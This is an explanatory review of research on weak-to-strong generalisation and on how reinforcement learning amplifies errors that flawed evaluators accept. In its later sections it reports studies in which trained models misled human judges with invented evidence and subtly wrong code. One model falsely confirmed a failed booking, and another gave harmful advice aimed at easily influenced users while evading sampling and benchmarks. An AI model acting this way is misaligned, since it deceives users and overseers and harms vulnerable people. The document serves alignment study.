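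In one of several tests of this warning, the student was a simple classifier that used a model's internal features, and the supervisor was another classifier that could use only some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the supervisor's errors were instead random flips at the same overall rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The 1,000-question calculation showed the same contrast between predictable and random errors.

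A harsher test added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating that opinion, and it mostly did. Recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence method from about 80% to 5%. The student hadn't lost any ability or knowledge, so the results on the original benchmarks depended heavily on how hard the supervisor was to predict.

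Training on wrong labels doesn't necessarily remove the right answer from the model. On some of the benchmarks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to find the correct answers. The probe, which itself needed correct labels for training, was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model had trained on the weak labels. The second figure was noticeably better than the accuracy of the trained model's own answers. The flawed training had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model still repeated some of its supervisor's errors.

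### What later theory adds

Later theoretical work has tried to explain when a student will improve on its supervisor. Some of it builds on a result by Charikar and colleagues (2024), which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives as

$$\text{student error} \leq \text{supervisor error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon)$$

The misfit measures how much the student disagrees with its supervisor's labels. If the leftover term ε is small, more disagreement means more improvement. In the 100-question example, the student disagrees with its supervisor 26 times and is right in 23 of those cases, so it gains 23 − 3 = 20 points. Disagreement helps only because the student is usually right when it disagrees. The same paper criticises these analyses for often assuming that the student can represent the correct answer, without explaining why a larger student is usually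 needed.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies two conditions for a good result. The supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long. The second condition fits the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw.

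More recent papers describe which errors get through. In the mathematical model of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student copies its teacher's error one for one in whatever it learns from the teacher, and suppresses the error elsewhere. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a similar result for linear students trained on squared error. In the simplest case, they split a supervisor's error *e* into a part that the student can represent, *Pe*, and a part that it can't, *Qe*:

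$$\text{supervisor error} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2, \qquad \text{student error} = A + \|Pe\|^2$$

*A* is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. Suppose *A* is 2 and the supervisor's error of 5 consists of parts of size 4 and 1. A student that can represent only the small part has an error of 3 and beats the supervisor, while one that can represent only the large part has an error of 6 and does worse. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, in which the supervisors have equal errors.

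They also show that a developer cannot always tell which situation applies from unlabelled data, however much there is. They construct two cases that have the same supervisor answers and the same student answers, but different best supervisor weights. A developer can find out which situation applies with a limited number of correct labels. In a simulation, a supervisor's accuracy had a correlation of 0.34 with its value to the student when errors were structured, and 0.70 when they had no particular direction.

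These results apply to simplified students, and Li and Cai tested theirs only on synthetic data. If something similar holds for language models, common human misconceptions are worrying, because a language model's training data contains many statements of them and the model can represent them very well.

### Learning when to trust a label

If student models copy predictable errors, developers can try to remove those errors before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether each of a weak model's labels was right, using the weak model's internal activations as it finished its answer. They trained this filter on questions with known answers, applied it to other datasets, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right.

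In one test on general-knowledge questions, a model with 1 billion parameters supervised a student model with 13 billion. The supervisor was right 43.1% of the time. The student scored 73.8% with no extra training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% after training on filtered labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Training on filtered labels therefore produced almost all of the improvement that training on correct labels did.

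The same figures show how misleading the 2023 measure can be. On that measure, the student trained on unfiltered labels recovered 83% of the gap, but the untrained student was already at 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student, which puts the recovery at only 12%.

On chess puzzles, some students did better with filtered labels than with the official answers. The largest Qwen student scored 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with official answers, even though its supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. About 5% of the labels the filter kept disagreed with the official answers, but correcting them lowered the student's score to 43.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from which puzzles the filter selected, and the filter tended to select easier ones. The method was less successful with another model family, whose largest student scored 41.5%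 with filtered labels and 54.5% with official answers.

This filter would be hard to use on a human supervisor, because nobody can read a rater's internal activations. An AI grader's activations can be read, so the method might suit the growing share of training that uses AI feedback. The filter also needs correct answers to learn from, which would be hardest to get on tasks that people can't judge. It became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

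### When the preferences come from somewhere else

A student model can outperform its supervisor on familiar data and still have learned something narrow. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models with about 8 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 2 billion. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset, then tested it on the other two of the same kind.

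One Llama student trained on UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on new UltraFeedback examples and by 5.8 points on a second dataset, but by only 0.6 on a third. Rewarding confidence, which had worked well on the 2023 benchmarks, gave mixed results. One Qwen student trained this way on harmlessness data beat its supervisor on that dataset but did slightly worse than it on another.

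Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset was pulling the model away from useful features it had learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty for moving its internal activations too far from their starting values. The Llama student's advantage on the third dataset rose from 0.6 to 4.4 points, and results improved in most of the other comparisons too. This supports the optimists' view that pretraining already supplies useful concepts, and suggests that narrow feedback can damage them. But even with the penalty, one Qwen student did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

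On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students fell short of the ceiling by an average of 6.4 points. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those points to weak supervision, so most of the shortfall would have remained if the students had trained on the original preference labels. The datasets differ in their prompts, writing styles and instructions to raters, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

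This is closer to RLHF than a yes-or-no benchmark is, because it uses real preference data and reward models. But it has the same limitation as the ChatGPT task. The test labels are preferences, so the scores measure how well a student predicts another group's judgements, not whether it has learned to recognise mistakes that every group of raters would miss.

### From easy questions to hard ones

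Weak-to-strong experiments train a model on labels that contain errors. Easy-to-hard experiments test what Christiano called the naive strategy of training only on questions that people can answer reliably.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from how often human players solve them. They trained models on easy puzzles and their correct answers, then tested them on harder ones. The models usually improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did about as well as the same models without this training, or slightly worse.

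Results on the language benchmarks were better. Burns and colleagues defined a question as easy if even small models could reliably answer it. Large models that trained only on easy questions often did well on the full test, although adding harder training questions generally helped. In another experiment, students also did well after training on the questions that GPT-4 ranked as easiest. But GPT-4's rankings were unreliable. It tended to rate long questions as hard even when small models could answer them, so some hard questions may have ended up in the easy group.

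The mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues is a newer and more demanding version. They trained their filter on MATH, a widely available set of competition problems, and used it to choose labels for a harder set. They then trained the student on those labels by reinforcement learning and tested it on AIME, a difficult American competition. The supervisor solved 4.3% of the AIME problems. An 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.6%, while a student trained on correct labels reached 27.4%.

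About 31% of the labels the filter kept were wrong, and the student reached 26.0% even when trained on unfiltered labels. So the student hadn't learned to answer as its supervisor would. One likely reason is that a weak model's wrong answers to hard mathematics problems are difficult to predict, so a student can't easily learn to reproduce them. Correct solutions share methods that the student can reuse.

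People's mistakes about code or medical advice may be much more regular than that. The easy-to-hard experiments also can't fully distinguish the two rules, because they usually don't record what a fallible judge would have said about the hard questions. A chess model that fails on a difficult puzzle may be unable to solve it. A better test would use hard questions that the student can answer and a judge whose mistakes on them the student can predict. The student's wrong answers would then show whether it had reached the limit of its ability or was giving the judge's answer.

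## How reinforcement learning can multiply the mistakes that pass

In the weak-to-strong experiments, a student trains on a fixed list of labels. If the supervisor gets 40 answers out of 100 wrong, the list contains the same 40 errors throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples. When an accepted error earns a reward, the model becomes more likely to repeat it, so the error appears more often in the next batch of answers and earns more reward.

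The same loop also reinforces correct answers, so hidden mistakes spread only if they gain probability faster than correct answers do. When training penalises drift from the original model, the best possible policy keeps two equally rewarded answers in their original ratio, but the many small updates of real training can favour one over the other.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues divide a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. They write *p* for the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts, and *q* for the share of accepted answers that are errors. Their evaluator never rejects correct work, so the probability of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*). Here is a run in which both *p* and *q* rise:

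| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, *p* | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Errors among the accepted answers, *q* | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers, *p*(1 − *q*) | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Accepted errors, *pq* | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Rejected answers, 1 − *p* | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The average reward equals *p*, so it rises by 0.20. A developer who watches only the reward sees the failure rate halve, but correctness drops by 0.06 and accepted errors become more than five times as common.

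A rising *q* doesn't always reduce correctness. With *p* at 0.80, *q* could have risen as far as 0.325 and the model would still have given 54 correct answers in 100. Correctness falls when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the rate at which errors replace correct answers among passing answers, and the right side is the rate at which correct answers increase because more answers pass.

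Researchers had already seen this pattern in RLHF with learned reward models, and they call it over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers improves, peaks and then declines. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used in training stopped carrying over to the other one. A second reward model of this kind can expose quirks of the first, but not mistakes that the raters approved, because those are in both halves of the data.

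### Two forces that change the share of errors

To work out when *q* grows, Moya and colleagues assume that the evaluator never changes and that training takes infinitely small steps in exactly the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Real training takes larger steps, in a direction estimated from a small sample of answers.

For each group of answers, let *s* be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The subscripts *G*, *H* and *N* stand for correct answers, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected answers. If *z* is the log-odds of an accepted answer being an error, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), then

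$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) affects only the speed, and it shrinks towards zero as the evaluator comes to accept everything. The sum in the brackets determines whether the share of errors grows.

Hack bias comes from the model sampling its own errors. When errors make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to each update. Hack bias is never negative and grows with *q*, so errors that are already spreading tend to spread faster.

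Leakage depends on what else the model learns when it learns to prefer correct answers to rejected ones. It is positive if the same change favours accepted errors more than correct answers. In the median task, the wrong function that passes the tests is shorter than the correct one. If most of the rejected functions are long and tangled, the model learns to write shorter code, which favours the wrong function. If most of them are too short because they don't sort the list, the model learns to write longer code, which favours the correct function. Leakage is then negative, and it reverses the growth of errors if its magnitude is larger than the hack bias.

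In the simplest case, a model has one possible answer of each kind and a separate adjustable number for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the share of errors grows only if errors already make up more than half of the accepted answers. This is because the accepted answer that the model samples more often gains more from the reward.

Real models have shared parameters, which can change this threshold substantially. Moya and colleagues show this in a simulation with a simple policy. In every run, the evaluator initially accepted two thirds of the answers, and 30% of the accepted answers were errors. The runs differed only in the features of the rejected answers.

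| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | Correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rose, then fell |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rose throughout |

In the middle case, errors start to increase once *q* exceeds 0.25. Correctness kept improving when the researchers started with *q* at 0.1, but fell from the beginning when they started at 0.5. A developer can't work out in advance which case applies, because calculating the leakage requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

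Egashira and colleagues found something similar when they extended their "Certainly" and "python" experiments to many other trigger phrases. Performance collapsed when the phrase was already fairly common and tended to appear in wrong answers. When a common phrase tended to appear in right answers, performance usually only plateaued. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers became rarer and did no damage, because the rewards for correct answers pushed the model away from them.

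### Why some accepted errors don't spread

In Zhang's experiments with leaky test suites, accepted errors didn't multiply. Zhang trained three small coding models for 400 steps on programming tasks with about three tests each. The share of accepted errors stayed flat in two models and fell in the third, and it didn't grow in a run twice as long either. Before training, the models were already writing the wrong programs that the tests later rewarded.

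Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many problems shared the same one. The checker's overall error rate was the same in every case.

Before this training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16% on average, though results varied widely between runs. Some runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. With GRPO, the share fell by 10 percentage points in the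 first case and rose by 66 in the second.

Mistakes that pass can multiply because all the problems share one set of parameters. Training on a problem where the answer "17" passes makes the model more likely to say "17" on every problem, and training on one where it fails makes the model less likely to. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems where the same error passed no longer mattered.

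In a simplified version of the theory, a wrong answer becomes more common if the fraction of problems on which it passes is higher than the model's overall pass rate. If the model passes 60% of the time, an error that passes on 80% of problems will spread, and one that passes on 30% will shrink. An error can therefore spread early in training and decline later, once the model's pass rate has risen above the error's own.

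The learning rate matters too. At the two highest rates they tried with their main training method, even isolated errors grew, and accuracy collapsed.

Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that Zhang's errors didn't spread because each was specific to one programming task. This is only a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the overlap in those test suites, and under their own theory, isolated errors would shrink rather than hold steady. If it is right, the most worrying errors in RLHF are those that pass on almost any prompt, such as sounding more confident than the evidence supports.

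Whether a checker's errors are consistent or scattered also affects which ones a developer should fix first. The same researchers compared two repairs to a checker that each removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the error that passed everywhere led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing the scattered errors led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

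### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't, in general, catch accepted errors by studying the training run, even with a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter update.

The median task shows why, because its five tests use only odd-length lists. For an even-length list, one program averages the two middle entries and another returns the lower of the two. The developer wanted the average, so the second program is an accepted error. But some people define the median as the lower entry, and if the developer had wanted that, the first program would be the error. The tests would have given the same verdicts either way, so training from the same model with the same random choices would have produced the same updates and the same record.

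Three limits follow from this. First, no alarm based only on the record can distinguish a run with accepted errors from one without them, because the two records can be identical. Second, even a developer who knows that errors exist can't be sure which accepted answers are wrong. For any accepted answer, a method that uses only the record will misjudge it at least half the time under some possible definition of correctness. Third, no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct answers. Making the lower-entry program less common reduces errors under one definition but reduces correct answers under the other.

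The drift penalty has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on which answers are correct. It does limit the damage. If accepted errors make up 6% of the starting model's answers and the average KL divergence stays at 0.02, accepted errors can't exceed 16% of the trained model's answers. But the penalty can also hold back improvement. In one of the multiplication experiments where training was reducing the errors, a strong penalty stopped the reduction and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

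These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness, but some monitors could still work. A person who reads the programs and knows which median the developer wanted can easily spot the error, and a capable AI monitor might too. Both would be using knowledge about the task that isn't in the evaluator's verdicts.

### Checking some of the accepted answers

An audit provides that knowledge by showing whether an accepted answer is correct. Auditing the median programs' answers for one list of even length would show which program is wrong.

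The simplest way to use audits is to add a correction to each update that makes the audited errors less likely. However, correct answers and accepted errors often have a lot in common, so this can make correct answers less likely too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, a step called projection. If *g* is the direction that raises acceptance fastest and *h* is the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, the correction is

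$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets its strength. Because the correction leaves acceptance unchanged for the moment, any probability that it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. It still has to be strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards errors from the ordinary reward. The proof also assumes that the audits are always right and cover every accepted error that the model might produce.

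Auditing every answer would be expensive, so the method can also audit a random sample. If it audits a quarter of the accepted answers, it counts each error it finds four times. This gives the right correction on average, although the correction from a single batch can be in the wrong direction.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt had six digits, and the model had to replace each digit with a pair of digits from a table. The evaluator checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair but wrong earlier digits, so copying the hint always passed but was always a mistake. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that would fail. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with and without audits, and averaged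 the results over five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | one quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | one quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

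Without audits, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, an average of only 72 per run, reversed this. Projection made little difference by the end but helped early on. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness was 85% with projection and about 66% without it.

The experiment shows that a model can lose nearly all of its correct behaviour while its reward approaches the maximum, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers had taught the model the shortcut in advance, the shortcut worked on every prompt, and accepted errors already outnumbered correct answers when reinforcement learning began. These conditions were close to ideal for hack bias. They also made auditing unusually easy, because every copied hint was an example of the same mistake.

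Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tried limited audits on larger models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. In their main experiment, the model solved programming problems but could also pass by writing its own test function, which the grader would run. At the start, about a quarter of its answers passed this way. Without audits, that share rose to 53%.

Auditing a third of the accepted answers either nearly eliminated accepted errors or had little effect, depending on which answers were audited. When the researchers picked groups of answers at random, between 36% and 52% of the answers were still accepted errors at the end of training. When they started with the prompts on which the fewest answers had passed, accepted errors fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it reinforces an accepted error most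 when nearly all the other answers fail, and catching errors on those prompts helps most.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of which prompts to audit. A pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. If the only passing answers to a prompt are errors and the audit lowers them all to 0.5, every answer has the same score and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lowering the errors to −2.5 puts them below ordinary failures, so the model learns to avoid them. In a comparison that audited the eight prompts with the fewest passes at each step, lowering errors to 0.5 left accepted errors at 46%, while lowering them to −2.5 reduced accepted errors to 0.04%.

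The audits also had to cover enough of the accepted answers. Checking 20% was sufficient, but checking 10% with the same penalty and selection rule wasn't. The projected correction also had to be changed, because its original form ruined the model in a single step when training updated all the parameters. Moya and colleagues had updated only a small set of added parameters.

Egashira and colleagues used a cruder form of auditing, in which an exact checker replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten recovered most of the improvement in a run that would otherwise have reached a plateau. A run that would otherwise have collapsed required the exact checker on every second step. In most of these runs, the model kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

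All these audits used an exact answer or a much better set of tests. With a human auditor, or an AI grader that shares the evaluator's blind spots, some errors the evaluator accepted would also pass the audit. The correction would then favour those errors along with the correct answers.

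## Evidence from experiments and from deployed models

To find out which rule a model has learned, a researcher needs cases where the truth and the evaluator's verdict differ, and a measure of the truth that was not used in training. If the only measure is the evaluator used in training, every mistake that evaluator accepts counts as a success. The weak-to-strong experiments met both conditions, but their supervisors were small models, and people may be much easier for a model to predict.

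### What a test has to measure

A rise in approval does little to distinguish the two rules, because we would expect it under both. The share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves can also mislead, although it looks more informative. The median task is an example, using the same starting model as before. The first three columns of figures count functions in every 100.

| | Correct | Hidden mistakes | Detectable mistakes | Wrong answers that pass | Passing answers that are wrong |
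|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 60 | 14% | 25% |
| After training, passive form | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| After training, active form | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

The share of wrong answers that pass rises from 14% to 100% in both trained models. In the passive case, it rises only because training has removed the answers that fail, and hidden mistakes are no more common relative to correct answers than before. The last column shows the difference between the two forms, so a study has to report how many answers are correct as well as how many wrong ones pass.

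A control run that trains the same model by the same method but rewards correct answers can also help show whether the model could have done better. If correctness improves only in the control run, the flawed evaluator probably prevented the improvement in the original run.

An experiment must use human judges to show that a model fools people, because a model can also raise its score by exploiting a quirk of the reward model that any person would spot. That is a much smaller problem, since a developer who reads a few of the answers will notice it.

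### Wrong answers that people came to accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an experiment with nearly all of these parts. They tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct, even when nobody asks for deception or intends to reward it.

The experiments used two tasks. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and write an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already settled which answers were right. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

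The main training runs used neither of these measures of the truth. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a simple substitute. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

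The models were small, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. After training, people judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programming judges, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

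| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved | Implied rise in accepted errors, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | about 11 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | about 8 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | about 14 |

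Correctness barely increased in any of the three set-ups. On the questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading set-up and 18.3 points in programming.

The last column follows from the other figures. Approved answers are either correct or accepted errors, and the evaluators' mistakes are either accepted errors or rejections of correct answers. Adding the approval rate to the error rate and subtracting the correctness rate therefore leaves twice the rate of accepted errors:

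$$\Delta(\text{accepted errors}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Delta\,\text{approval} + \Delta\,\text{error rate} - \Delta\,\text{correctness}\bigr)$$

The figures in the column are based on zero change in correctness, and each point of real improvement would lower the result by half a point. In programming, accepted errors account for nearly all of the rise in approval. A larger share of the approved answers was wrong after training than before, which is the active form.

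The evaluators' comments suggest how the models did it. On the reading task, the untrained model often argued for one answer and then ended up defending the other. After RLHF, the model's arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up a quotation with statistics on how much open-access publishing would add to national economies, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

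On the programming task, wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. They also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on testing.

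Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Evaluators didn't try less hard with the trained models' work, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task either way and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

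The control run supports the view that the reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct choices and programs that passed every test, correctness went up and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. This reward did not depend on the quality of the model's explanations, and on the reading task they were so unpersuasive that many evaluators answered "not sure".

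Researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe on the model's internal activations. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

### A grader without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* after trying to build on them. They reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy on the reading task with the general reward model. But the trained model gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose "B" for 88.5% of questions. A model that reads the passage and weighs the answers shouldn't favor one letter so strongly, so they went through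 the code.

In the experiment, the reward model scored the model's argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. Because it had no access to the story, it could reward arguments that sounded correct but could reward correctness only by luck.

The model being trained saw only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as not containing enough.

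These figures leave very little room for improvement in accuracy. A model that answered correctly whenever the shortened story was sufficient, and guessed otherwise, would get 13.6% of the validation examples right by reading and half of the remaining 86.4% right by luck, for a total of about 57%. The original model started at about 52%, so it could gain perhaps five points by reading more carefully. It could gain far more reward by arguing better.

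Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version of this set-up. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had ended at about 50%.

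In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the grader without a text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as it had to, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing stories don't fully explain the original decline, which also depended on the older model or the original instructions. Chandna and colleagues didn't separate these two causes, but the effect is fragile either way.

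Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. The set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions before the model saw them. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which favours dense code and might explain why evaluators found the trained model's programs hard to read. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect on programming, and they didn't re-run that experiment.

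Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. A person with a few minutes to judge an answer can't check it against a long document, they said, and earlier studies of weak judges had withheld the text for the same reason. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone or written a reward for deception, and they argued that fooling real people went well beyond what the reward model had taught. They also said that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, particularly outside the richest laboratories. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

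The reply is right that a study of flawed evaluators needs a flawed evaluator, but Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as a standard pipeline. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission. The reward model also had much less information than the human readers it stood in for, who had the passage in front of them. Limited time for evaluators is no reason to withhold most of the story from the model that has to answer.

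Nobody has repeated the human study, so its finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. For reading, though, the finding comes from an unusual situation in which the evaluator couldn't check the answer and the model usually couldn't determine it. Hidden mistakes increased, as in the active form, but the model lost little correctness because little was achievable in the first place.

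The accuracy results from the corrected run show no sign of the active form, but they don't rule out the passive form. The model still got 28% of questions wrong, and no human evaluator has reviewed those answers to see how many would pass.

The programming result is the stronger of the two. Its training reward came from two easy tests, and ordinary training also uses weak test suites. The control run, which used a better reward, improved correctness, so the model had some room to improve that it didn't use under the two-test reward. The experiment is reasonable evidence of the active form, but the size of the effect remains doubtful until somebody re-runs it with complete problem descriptions and a longer limit on programs.

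### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, where the feedback came from users instead of paid raters. Carroll had studied user feedback earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

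Users' ratings appeal to developers because they cost nothing and arrive constantly. They usually come as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one conversation, without a second answer for comparison. Williams and colleagues therefore used KTO, a training method that can learn from single ratings. In each round, the current model held many conversations, the researchers selected the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and training made the model more likely to produce conversations like the best. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

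In one setting, a user asks the model to make a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The tool's message also tells the model not to give false information. The untrained model reported the problem, but simulated users tended to rate it lower for doing so. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, or keep asking for details without mentioning the error.

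The theory of partial observability did not cover cases like the false confirmation, in which the agent writes the report that the evaluator relies on. When an agent can only hide an error, the evaluator still has some doubt about what happened, but an agent that can claim success removes that doubt and gets the rating that a real success would have earned.

In three other settings, simulated users discussed their personal problems, asked for advice about risky choices, or asked about politics. The trained model encouraged one user to take heroin before an important evening at work, and told a transplant patient that missing a dose of medication wouldn't make much difference. The starting model had behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Hidden mistakes therefore multiplied during training, and this is the active form at its plainest. (Only the simulated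 users approved of them. Anyone else reading the conversation would be appalled.)

Few real people would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population of simulated users for the conversations about personal problems. Only 2% were easy to influence, and the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model was given notes about each user from earlier conversations, and it learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else.

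In one comparison, the trained model received the same message twice, from a chef who had been shouting at his staff and wife, but with different notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When the notes described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

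This targeting makes the behaviour very hard to find by sampling. If the model misbehaves with everyone in the 2% and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain two bad ones on average, and none about 13% of the time. Public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity didn't detect the change either, since the model trained on the mixed population scored about the same as it had before training.

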